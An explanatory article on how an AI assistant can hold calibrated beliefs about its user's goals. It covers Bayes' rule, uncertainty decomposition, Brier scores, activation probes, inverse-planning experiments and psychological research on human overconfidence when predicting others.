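# Calibrated uncertainty in an AI assistant's model of its user

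## What does it mean for an assistant's picture of its user to be calibrated?

An AI assistant built on a language model has to work out what its user wants from what the user types, which often leaves several possibilities open. When a shopper writes "I need something to keep him busy", "him" could mean a toddler, a retired father or a dog left alone all day, and each calls for a different purchase. The example comes from *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well assistants find out what people want. A language model played the shopper, and the intended purchase was a toy excavator for children aged three and over. After openings this vague, 14 language models picked the right task from 15 candidates in 22 to 32% of conversations on average, depending on the kind of task, compared with 48% for people.

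Nobody could get every guess about a user right, but an assistant's confidence can still match how often it is right. Statisticians call this match *calibration*. If an assistant is calibrated, seven in ten of the claims it holds with 70% confidence should be true.

An assistant's *user model* is what it takes to be true about the user's goals (buying a present for a child), preferences (something cheap and noisy) and attributes (probably a parent). The model may be inside the network, in a memory file that carries over between conversations, or in a separate program. We can ask whether it is calibrated only if we treat it as a *belief*, meaning a probability distribution over the user's possible goals or attributes. Calling it a belief does not imply that the system is conscious.

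### How the belief should move

Bayes' rule fixes how a belief ought to change when the user adds something. The assistant starts from a *prior*, the probability of each goal before the new message. It multiplies each prior by a *likelihood*, the probability that a person with that goal would have sent that message, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. That gives the *posterior*:

P(goal | message) = P(message | goal) × P(goal) / P(message)

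Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's prior is 50% that the shopper is buying for a child, 30% for a father and 20% for a dog. The shopper then adds, "he destroys everything I buy him". A parent would write that with probability 0.2, a dog owner with probability 0.5, and someone shopping for their father with probability 0.01. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 for the child, 0.1 for the dog and 0.003 for the father, so the posterior is about 49% child, 49% dog and 1.5% father. A child is about as likely as before, but a dog is now equally likely, so an assistant that keeps recommending children's toys has failed to update.

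The posterior then becomes the prior for the next turn. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) writes the rule in this turn-by-turn form, though it uses "user model" to mean only the likelihood. It also notes that nobody can list every intent that language can express, and that trustworthy likelihoods are hard to obtain. Bayesian theory of mind derives likelihoods by inverse planning, which means working out how a person with each goal would act. Experimenters often shrink the problem instead. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a flight-booking task in which a traveller cares about departure time, duration, stops and price, each with one of five weights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees which of three flights the traveller prefers, and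 a computer can calculate the exact posterior after each round.

Two quantities describe such beliefs. *Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is:

H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

It is zero when one goal has all the probability and highest when every goal is equally likely (3.9 bits for 15 candidates). In the example it falls from 1.49 bits to 1.10. Low entropy is no evidence of accuracy, since an assistant that is certain about the dog has an entropy of zero even if the shopper has no dog. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one belief p lies from another belief q:

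KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂ (p / q)

It is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. The destructive-child message moves the belief by 0.57 bits by this measure. Tsvilodub and colleagues use the same measure to compare a language model's belief about the traveller with the one Bayes' rule gives.

### Doubt about the user and doubt about the world

Some of an assistant's uncertainty has nothing to do with its user. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question "Who won the race?". Suppose the user is equally likely to mean either of two races, and the assistant knows who won each. Its answer then has one bit of uncertainty, and asking which race the user means would remove all of it. If the race is clear but the assistant's training left it equally unsure between two names,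 the uncertainty is also one bit, but the assistant should look up the result because asking the user would waste time. If the race is tomorrow, between two evenly matched runners, the uncertainty is again one bit, and neither asking the user nor looking it up would remove it.

The total is the same in all three cases, which is why a single confidence score cannot tell an assistant what to do next. Vashurin and colleagues split it. Write z for the user's intent and w for one plausible setting of the model's parameters. Let q(z,w) be the distribution over answers given both, q(w) its average over intents, and q the average over everything. Then

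H(q) = E[H(q(z,w))] + E[KL(q(z,w) ‖ q(w))] + E[KL(q(w) ‖ q)]

where E means "on average". The first term is leftover randomness, the second is uncertainty about what the user means, and the third is the model's own ignorance. They tested the split with small Gemma models on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Their yardstick was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so that 0.5 is guessing. The second term reached about 0.66. Total entropy managed 0.52, close to useless. On a second set, where the experimenters had damaged clear questions on purpose, total entropy did nearly as well as the second term (0.74 against 0.78 for the smaller model), so the gain depends on the material.

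If the same runner won both races, the assistant is still one bit unsure which race the user means, but the second term is zero because both readings lead to the same answer. Uncertainty about the user matters for action only where it changes what the assistant should do. The value of information builds on this by measuring how much the answer to a question would improve the outcome.

More training data will not remove this kind of uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out and does not name a country. Even a model that had memorized every release date could not determine which one to give, because only the user knows which country they mean. They cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.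 They also doubt that the older distinction between "reducible" and "irreducible" uncertainty holds in conversation, where one follow-up question can make irreducible uncertainty reducible. Vashurin and colleagues partly answer this by defining each term relative to a fixed state of information, either before or after the user has clarified.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A single prediction of 0.6 is hard to fault, because the event either happens or does not. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 shows up over many cases, where we expect about 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 to occur and about 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines predictions as calibrated on a set of events if their sum equals the number of events that occur. The more familiar definition applies the same test separately to all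 the predictions of 0.6, all those of 0.7, and so on.

If an assistant is 70% sure of each of 100 users' goals but is right about only 50 of them, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The *Brier score* penalizes this error. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the goal was right, 0 if not), so lower is better. Each of the 50 correct guesses adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total and each of the 50 wrong ones adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for a mean of 0.29. If the assistant had reported 50% for every user, its score would have been 0.25, which is lower by 0.04, the square of the 20-point error.

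The damage to decisions can be larger than that suggests. Suppose that acting on the guess gains one point when it is right and loses a point and a half when it is wrong, while holding back gains nothing. Acting is then worthwhile only above 60% confidence. The assistant at 70% acts on every user and expects a total of 25 points, but it ends up with minus 25. An assistant at 50% would have held back. Höltgen proves more generally that if predictions are calibrated on the cases that carry the same stakes, a policy's actual benefit equals its expected benefit.

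An assistant can be calibrated without learning anything about individual users. If half of all shoppers who write "keep him busy" want a child's toy, an assistant that reports 50% for every one of them is perfectly calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point about a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days, and calls calibration a minimal requirement. An assistant that reads the conversation might instead report 90% for half of the shoppers and 10% for the rest. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second want a toy, this assistant is also calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, 0.09 instead of 0.25.

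The score therefore mixes calibration with what forecasters call sharpness or refinement, which is how far the predictions separate one case from another. A good total can hide a fault in either. An assistant that is always 95% sure of its favoured goal and right 85% of the time scores about 0.14, well ahead of a calibrated assistant that always reports 50%, although it is wrong three times as often as its confidence implies. Studies of user models need to report both parts, and many report neither. Dai and colleagues, for example, sort conversations into categories such as "confidently wrong" and "honestly uncertain" by whether the entropy of the assistant's final belief is below or above the median of all runs. This is useful for comparing models, but "confident" here only means more confident than the typical run. If every assistant were far too sure of itself, some of their runs would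 still be labelled "honestly uncertain".

### Activations, words and actions

An assistant's confidence can show in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It can also show in words, such as a stated percentage or "I'm not sure", and in actions, such as whether the assistant asks, hedges or goes ahead with a task. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats conversational moves as actions that show confidence. It classifies the evidence for a preference as established, uncertain or revised, and evaluates whether the assistant's move fits that evidence. An assistant that acts on a preference the user has barely hinted at is overconfident even if it never gives a number.

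Researchers have three main tools for studying an assistant's picture of its user beyond what the assistant says. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a model's activations, such as the probability that the user is a parent. Researchers keep it simple because a more flexible classifier could find patterns that the model itself doesn't represent. An *intervention* changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. If strengthening the "parent" signal makes the assistant recommend more toys, the signal plays a part in the recommendation. *Fine-tuning* changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. Tsvilodub and colleagues compare two fine-tuned versions of one model, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the traveller's true choices.

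In 2024 Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98, and took this as a sign of an internal user model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes without a language model, using counts of short runs of words and letters in the user's messages, and also got 0.91 to 0.98. The model may well hold a picture of its user, but these accuracies cannot show that it does, because the simulated users' wording revealed these attributes.

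The three places can also disagree. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong result into an earlier step without telling them. A probe told corrupted from clean problems almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98), but it was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. The activations therefore showed that something was wrong but gave no usable confidence in the answer. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values with indistinguishable error rates. Probes did better in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), where they recovered a well-calibrated confidence from an event-forecasting model whose stated probability distorted it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 10 tasks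 and 30 models, describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence, with a closer match on easier tasks and in stronger base models.

A model's actions can also be inconsistent with the confidence it states. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline hard factual questions, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. At the highest penalty, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and its choices to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence in about a quarter of the high-penalty cases.

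Stated confidence still helps to predict what a model will do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found in four models that verbal confidence and a confidence computed from the model's output probabilities each helped to predict when the model would decline to answer, though the two correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models come significantly closer to acting on the probabilities they state. These six studies of confidence and action deal mostly with sums, facts and forecasts, which are easier to check than a user's goal because somebody can look up the right answer.

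### One user, or a user without a goal

Calibration is a property of a set of cases, but an assistant talks to one person at a time. Suppose it is 70% sure that Alice wants a toy. She either wants one or doesn't, and nothing that happens with her can show that 70% was the right number. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with rain. No weather record could distinguish a world in which every day has a one-half chance of rain from a world in which half of the days, picked at random before time began, were certain to be wet.

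One can measure calibration only as an average over a group, and Alice belongs to many groups: everyone who typed that sentence, everyone who typed it in December, everyone who typed it after buying dog food. This is the *reference class problem*. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure about each of 100 users and right about 70 of them, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If 50 of them are parents and it is right about 45 of those, it is right about only 25 of the other 50, and for that half it is as overconfident as the assistant in the earlier example. The remedy is to test calibration within many groups at once. Roth and colleagues show that this can expose errors even without access to any "true" individual probability. When two models disagree about many people, one can find a large group on which their average predictions differ, count the outcomes, and prove that at least one model is wrong.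 These tests need a lot of data, however. By Höltgen's bound, an error of 20 percentage points will be measured as less than 5 in at most 0.4% of samples of 500 predictions, but few users give an assistant the chance to make 500 checkable guesses about them.

The other, more basic difficulty is that the user may not have a settled goal for the assistant to be right about. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and went through ten features with them one by one, such as neckline and material. None could state a preference on every feature when simply asked. Participants who asked for examples and got them then formed a preference in 85% of cases, compared with 75% for those who asked for and got an explanation.

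On this account the assistant still has a target, which the shopper has not reached yet. An assistant could be calibrated about what the shopper will want after seeing the options, and it could give some weight to the hypothesis that the shopper has no preference so far. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 paper on the construction of preference, which holds that people often build a preference when somebody asks for it, out of whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". If the shopper would settle on the excavator under one wording of the question and on a puzzle under another, there is no single goal behind the request. The assistant can then be calibrated only about how the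 shopper will answer a particular wording of a particular question, and its choice of question influences the answer.

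## How does Bayesian theory of mind infer what a person wants?

Bayesian theory of mind derives the likelihoods in Bayes' rule from the assumption that people tend to do what serves their goals. An observer who can work out what someone with each goal would do can reason backwards from what the person did to what they want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this with vision, which reverses computer graphics by recovering a scene from an image. *Inverse planning* similarly reverses planning by recovering a goal from the actions it led to.

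### From a choice back to a goal

For example, a traveller might be choosing between a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one. The observer starts with a set of possible goals, here only "save money" and "save time", and gives each a prior of 50%. The observer then works out how good each flight would be for a traveller with each goal. In this example, the flight that serves the goal has a *utility* of 1 and the other has a utility of 0.

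If travellers always picked the best flight, one choice would settle the matter. But people misread prices and click the wrong button, so the observer needs a rule that allows for mistakes. The usual one is the *softmax* rule:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × U(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × U(a, goal))

The sum runs over every action a that the person could have taken, U is the utility, and β is the *rationality parameter*. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that people choose at random when β = 0 and approach perfect rationality as β grows. For values in between, they usually pick the better option, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

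At β = 1, a traveller who wants to save money picks the cheap flight with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. A traveller who wants to save time picks it with probability 0.27. Suppose the observer sees the traveller choose the cheap flight. The posterior probability that the goal is to save money is then

(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

At β = 4 the two likelihoods are 0.98 and 0.02, and the same choice gives a posterior of 0.98. If the traveller picks the cheap flight twice, the posterior at β = 1 rises to 0.88.

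Each choice of the cheap flight multiplies the odds on "save money" by exp(β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 4. One choice at β = 4 therefore moves the belief as far as four choices at β = 1. But if one flight were both the cheapest and the fastest, travellers with either goal would be equally likely to pick it, and the posterior would stay at 50% for any β.

### Overrating people makes an observer overconfident

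Suppose travellers actually choose with β = 1, but the observer assumes β = 4. After one choice, the observer is 98% sure of the goal but right only 73% of the time, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by ignoring the choice and reporting 50% for every traveller.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this for robots that infer what people want from demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. As the assumed β rises, the robot's belief concentrates on fewer possible goals. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true goal falls exponentially with β. For a traveller in a hurry, the probability of clicking the cheap flight by accident is 0.27 at β = 1, 0.02 at β = 4 and 0.00005 at β = 10.

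In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, robots that assumed β = 1 did badly when the simulated person's choices were much noisier than that value implies. Robots did far better with a β estimated from 20 earlier responses, in which the person pursued goals that the experimenters had set. An airline could do something similar by asking customers to book flights for an imaginary traveller with known preferences. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, so the researchers advise guessing low when no good estimate is available.

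Underestimating β also has a downside. Suppose that acting on the inferred goal gains one point when it is right and loses five when it is wrong, so that acting is worthwhile only above 83% confidence. An observer who assumes β = 4 for travellers whose β is 1 acts after one choice, gets 73 out of 100 right and loses 62 points overall. An observer who assumes β = 1 for travellers whose β is 4 is only 73% confident after one choice, so does not act and misses out on about 88 points. If the traveller chose the cheap option again, that observer's confidence would rise to 88%, so caution usually requires only one more observation. The loss is greater if the traveller books only once.

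The softmax rule also fails when a person keeps making the same mistake, because it treats mistakes as if they were independent and should cancel out as choices accumulate. Suppose a website lists the cheapest flights first and a traveller always clicks the first one out of habit. After ten clicks, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives odds of 22,000 to 1 that the traveller wants to save money. A lower β only delays the error. At β = 0.1, the observer gives a probability of 73% after ten clicks, but reaches odds of 22,000 to 1 again after a hundred.

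Developers use the same rule when they train language models on human preferences, usually with one fixed β for all judgements. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that human errors are often systematic. They had a language model estimate how likely each judgement was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for the suspicious ones. Models trained this way preferred biased answers less often. But the experimenters had created the bias themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four by default, so we don't know how well the method would work with real annotators. Ghosal and colleagues are more optimistic about a single β, and report that fitting it to a person's choices improves inference even when that person has systematic biases.

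### Three maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations of a dot, described to them as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three possible goals marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The animations differed in the dot's path, the position of C, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

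The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change on the way, and in the third, it could have a stop to make before its final goal. The fourth used only the dot's latest move. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four paths and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and the human ratings.

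| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move model did almost as well as the best one in the first experiment, because most paths pointed straight at one goal. The difference came from a few cases. When the dot went round a wall with a gap in it, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, although its latest moves fitted both. A dot heading for B would have taken the short cut through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same detour left A and B about equally likely. The softmax rule sums over all the available actions because what an action reveals depends on what else the person could have done.

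No single model performed best in all three experiments, and the fixed-goal model failed completely at predicting the next route. Choosing which goals to consider matters as much as calculating their probabilities. If our traveller is really collecting points with an airline that happens to be cheap, an observer who considers only money and time will grow more certain that the goal is to save money, because a goal outside the set can never gain probability.

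The fitted values of β reflect the same problem. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model could treat a detour only as noise, so it fit best with a lower β, which means a noisier agent. A low β can therefore mean that a person is erratic or that the observer has missed the reason for what they did. The fitted β also depends on the scale of the utilities, since the rule uses only the product of the two. For example, a traveller who chooses erratically but has a strong preference for low prices can behave exactly like one who chooses consistently but has a weak preference.

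### Wanting a truck that isn't there

The dot in the mazes stood for someone who always knew where everything was. People often don't, and what they do depends on what they believe as well as what they want. A traveller might book the expensive flight because they wrongly think the cheap one charges extra for luggage. An observer who ignores that belief will conclude that the traveller doesn't care about money.

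*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to such cases. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner, although that truck never appears in the scene.

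To reach that conclusion, the model considers combinations of desires and beliefs, and updates them all together:

P(beliefs, desire, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

From right to left, the terms are the prior, what the student can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his belief, and how he acts on his new belief and his desire. The last term again uses the softmax rule, with a small penalty for each step. Walking past the Korean truck adds steps, so it makes sense only if he hoped for something better. His return shows that he wasn't hoping for the Lebanese truck.

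In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The model's correlation with their average ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The researchers then removed parts of the model. When they assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. When they removed the penalty for walking, it fell to 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A simpler method that used only the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62).

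A second experiment reversed the task by telling 176 people which food the walker preferred and asking them to infer from his path where three hidden food carts stood. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, and no alternative exceeded 0.63. This is good evidence that people combine beliefs, desires and costs when they interpret movement. But it applies only to people who act sensibly. The researchers left five of the original 78 scenarios out of the first analysis because no rational agent would have moved as the walker did in them.

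### From movements to sentences

An assistant rarely sees its user move, so it matters whether the account also works for language. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, found that people make similarly fine-grained inferences about what others think from simple referring expressions. For instance, someone who asks for "the small suitcase" probably believes there is more than one suitcase.

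Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied how people judge sentences about what somebody believes. They used a maze game in which a player wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the player may have to search boxes for the keys. A group of 42 people watched the player and wrote sentences about what the player believed. About 200 other people, in two groups, rated how likely a selection of these sentences was to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave new ratings as the player moved and opened boxes.

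In the model that Ying and colleagues compared with these ratings, a small language model translates each sentence into a formal statement about the player's probabilities, and inverse planning works out how well that statement fits what the player did. For example, "The player thinks there might be a key in box 1" counts as true if the player gives at least a 20% probability to a key being in box 1. The threshold is 70% for "likely" and 95% for "must". The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.76, or 0.81 when the researchers translated the sentences by hand. They had fitted the thresholds to the ratings, but the exact values mattered little, since even the worst-fitting thresholds they tried gave a correlation of 0.71.

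GPT-4o, the best multimodal language model tested, reached 0.52. It had pictures of the game, a written account of the player's moves, and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same scenario. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.23. GPT-4o often gave high ratings to sentences that people found quite unlikely, which suggests it gave too little weight to evidence against a claim. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so we can't infer from these scores how current models would do.

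The fit depends heavily on what the model assumes the player knows. In an earlier version of the task, the model in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the player knew where every key was, and its correlation with 100 participants' ratings of belief statements was 0.92. In the newer task, where the player could be ignorant or mistaken, a model with the same assumption had a correlation of only 0.10. An assistant that assumes its users know all their options could go wrong in the same way.

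### What the account predicts about uncertainty

Inverse planning gives a probability to every goal in the set, so its output includes uncertainty. That uncertainty should be high when behaviour fits several goals and fall when the person does something that only one goal explains. People's ratings followed this pattern in the mazes. They gave goals A and B similar probabilities while the dot was on the shortest path to both, and became confident in one once the dot turned towards it.

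Seeing more behaviour doesn't always make an observer more certain. In the food-cart experiment, people were less sure after one of the longest paths than after some shorter ones, because the walker had turned back more than once and several arrangements of open and closed carts could explain the route. The model was less certain too. Goals can also change, so old evidence should then count for less. If there is a one-in-four chance that our traveller has picked a goal afresh since the second cheap booking, the observer's belief should fall from 88% to 79% before the third booking.

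The observer's uncertainty also differs from the uncertainty of the person observed. An observer can be sure that a player has no idea where the key is, or unsure whether the player knows. Ying and colleagues' model represents the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Similarly, an assistant might know that a shopper hasn't decided yet, or might not know what the shopper has decided.

None of these experiments measured calibration, however. A correlation is high if two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even when one is more extreme. Ratings of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 correlate perfectly with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The researchers also chose β to fit people's ratings, so the models' confidence came partly from the ratings they were supposed to explain. And the researchers mostly compared averages. An average rating of 50% could come from 16 people who were all unsure, or from eight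 who were certain of A and eight certain of B.

In the ratings that Ying and colleagues examined more closely, people were less certain than the model and tended to avoid the ends of the scale. Lowering β made the model less certain but worsened its fit, so a wrong β doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers suggest that people may be unsure how probable something has to be before words like "likely" apply. People may also prefer to attribute beliefs that are good explanations of the behaviour they saw, a hypothesis that *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) investigates. If so, the belief an observer mentions may not be the one they find most probable.

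A model that agrees with people's judgments can still be wrong about the person observed, since people can misjudge each other. Baker and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that humans probably do plan efficiently when walking to lunch, but that people may carry the same assumption of rationality into areas where others plan badly. An observer who does that is using too high a β and will be too sure of what other people want.

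## Do people themselves judge others with the right amount of confidence?

The maze and food-truck experiments compared people's ratings with a model's predictions, but to test whether people are calibrated, researchers need to compare their judgments with the answers of the real people being judged. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how we read other minds, notes that psychologists have mostly studied how people make such inferences separately from how accurate they are. The studies of accuracy give a much less favorable picture of people's judgment.

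### Strangers, roommates and partners

*The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) reports five studies in which people predicted which of two responses a particular peer would give to various situations, and estimated the probability that each prediction was right. According to Open Textbooks' *Overconfidence* (2016), some students made predictions about their roommate and others about a fellow student they had just met and interviewed. Both groups were overconfident when their predictions were compared with the peer's own answers. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that confidence exceeded accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points over more than 10,000 judgements, which include a companion paper's data and some predictions that people made about themselves. At that rate, predictions made with 75% confidence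 come true 60 to 65% of the time.

Being close to someone doesn't seem to bring people's confidence in line with their accuracy. In *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, Swann and Gill (1997) had one member of each dating couple predict the other's answers to questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, self-views and favourite activities. They analysed up to 57 couples. Average confidence was about 80% on every questionnaire. People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four, but not significantly more accurate on any. Confidence correlated with accuracy on self-esteem (0.53), but hardly at all on the other three (−0.09 to 0.17).

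Swann and Gill suggest that details give us a richer picture of a person, which makes us more confident in our judgments even if the details are irrelevant. For example, learning that a partner gives to charity and goes to church might make someone surer that the partner has had few previous lovers. But if people with many previous lovers are just as likely to do both, Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged.

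*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on how well people understand each other. In one, people predicted on a seven-point scale how far someone would agree with 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". People who had just met the other person thought they had got 8.3 answers exactly right, but had actually got 3.4. People predicting their romantic partner's answers thought they had got 13.4 right, but had got 4.6. Random guessing would have produced about 3 correct answers. Romantic partners therefore got about one more answer right than people who had just met, but thought they had got about five more right.

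People aren't always overconfident, though. Eyal and colleagues found slight underconfidence on most standard tests of reading strangers' faces, eyes and postures. In one group, people identified the emotion on 18.9 of 24 faces and thought they had got 17.3. The exception was lie detection, where people got 4.9 of 10 right, no better than guessing, but thought they had got 6.4. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) describes the same pattern more generally, with people overestimating their performance on hard tasks and underestimating it on easy ones. Someone who can't tell how well they did may guess a middling score, which is too high after a hard test and too low after an easy one. But difficulty can't explain everything here, because people overestimated their success more with partners than with strangers, even though partners were slightly easier to predict.

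### Asking someone and imagining being them

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues tested what would help people predict their partner's opinions. In each of 104 couples, one person predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, while others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

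| What the predictor did first | Thought they got right | Got right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 12.60 | 4.90 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 13.48 | 3.95 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 14.45 | 7.43 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 13.53 | 6.35 |
| Asked about all the statements | 14.80 | 8.60 |

Asking helped, but only on the statements the couple had discussed, because the questionnaire's statements are largely unrelated to each other. Imagining gave people no new evidence. It didn't significantly change the number of exactly correct predictions, but it increased the average distance between prediction and answer from 1.46 points on the scale to 1.71.

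Overall, people thought they had got an average of 13.71 answers right, but the actual average was 6.20. Their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores (a correlation of 0.15). Those who had asked about everything rated their confidence at 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.30 in the control group, so people may not notice how much asking helps. Only exact predictions counted as right, so predicting a 6 when the partner answered 7 was a miss. Some people may have counted near misses when they estimated their scores, which would exaggerate their overconfidence.

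### Starting from one's own view

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that we start from our own view and adjust it step by step until we reach a plausible guess about someone else's, which may explain part of the error. In one experiment, 61 students tasted two colas after learning which was Coke and which was Pepsi. They then estimated what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. The average estimate was 64.8%, or 54.4% among students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate. In a pilot test, 50% of uninformed tasters got it right.

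Time pressure also affects these judgments. In another experiment, 96 students heard ambiguous voicemails. In one, a man called Tom calls a comedian hilarious. The students knew whether Tom had loved or hated the show, and they knew that the friend receiving the message didn't know this. When they had three seconds to answer, they expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages they knew to be sarcastic and 28% of those they knew to be sincere. Without the time limit, the figures were 50% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

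Epley and colleagues also tested whether people stop adjusting too early. One group of students estimated how many readers would take an ambiguous email as sincere, while another group gave the lowest and highest plausible figures. When students knew the writer was being sarcastic, the average estimate was 61% and the plausible range was 59 to 73%. When they knew the writer was sincere, the estimate was 78% and the range was 64 to 78%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own view.

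These experiments measured bias in people's judgements of what others would perceive, but didn't ask how confident people were in those judgements. Starting from one's own view can also be sensible. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had assumed their spouses agreed with them.

### Updating too little

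Psychologists had found another shortfall in a simpler task. One bag of chips is 60% red and 40% blue, and another is 40% red and 60% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones, putting each back before the next draw. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. The final odds are therefore 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, which makes the probability that it is the mostly red bag 84%. Someone who answers 70% has updated too little.

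In a 1968 chapter, *Conservatism in human information processing*, Ward Edwards reports that people change their opinions in a very orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but by too little. He called this *conservatism*. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments to see what affects the shortfall. It didn't depend on the priors or on how much data people had seen, but it was smaller when each piece of data was weaker evidence. People came closest to Bayes' rule when they answered in odds on a logarithmic scale, so the shortfall may arise partly when people turn a belief into a number.

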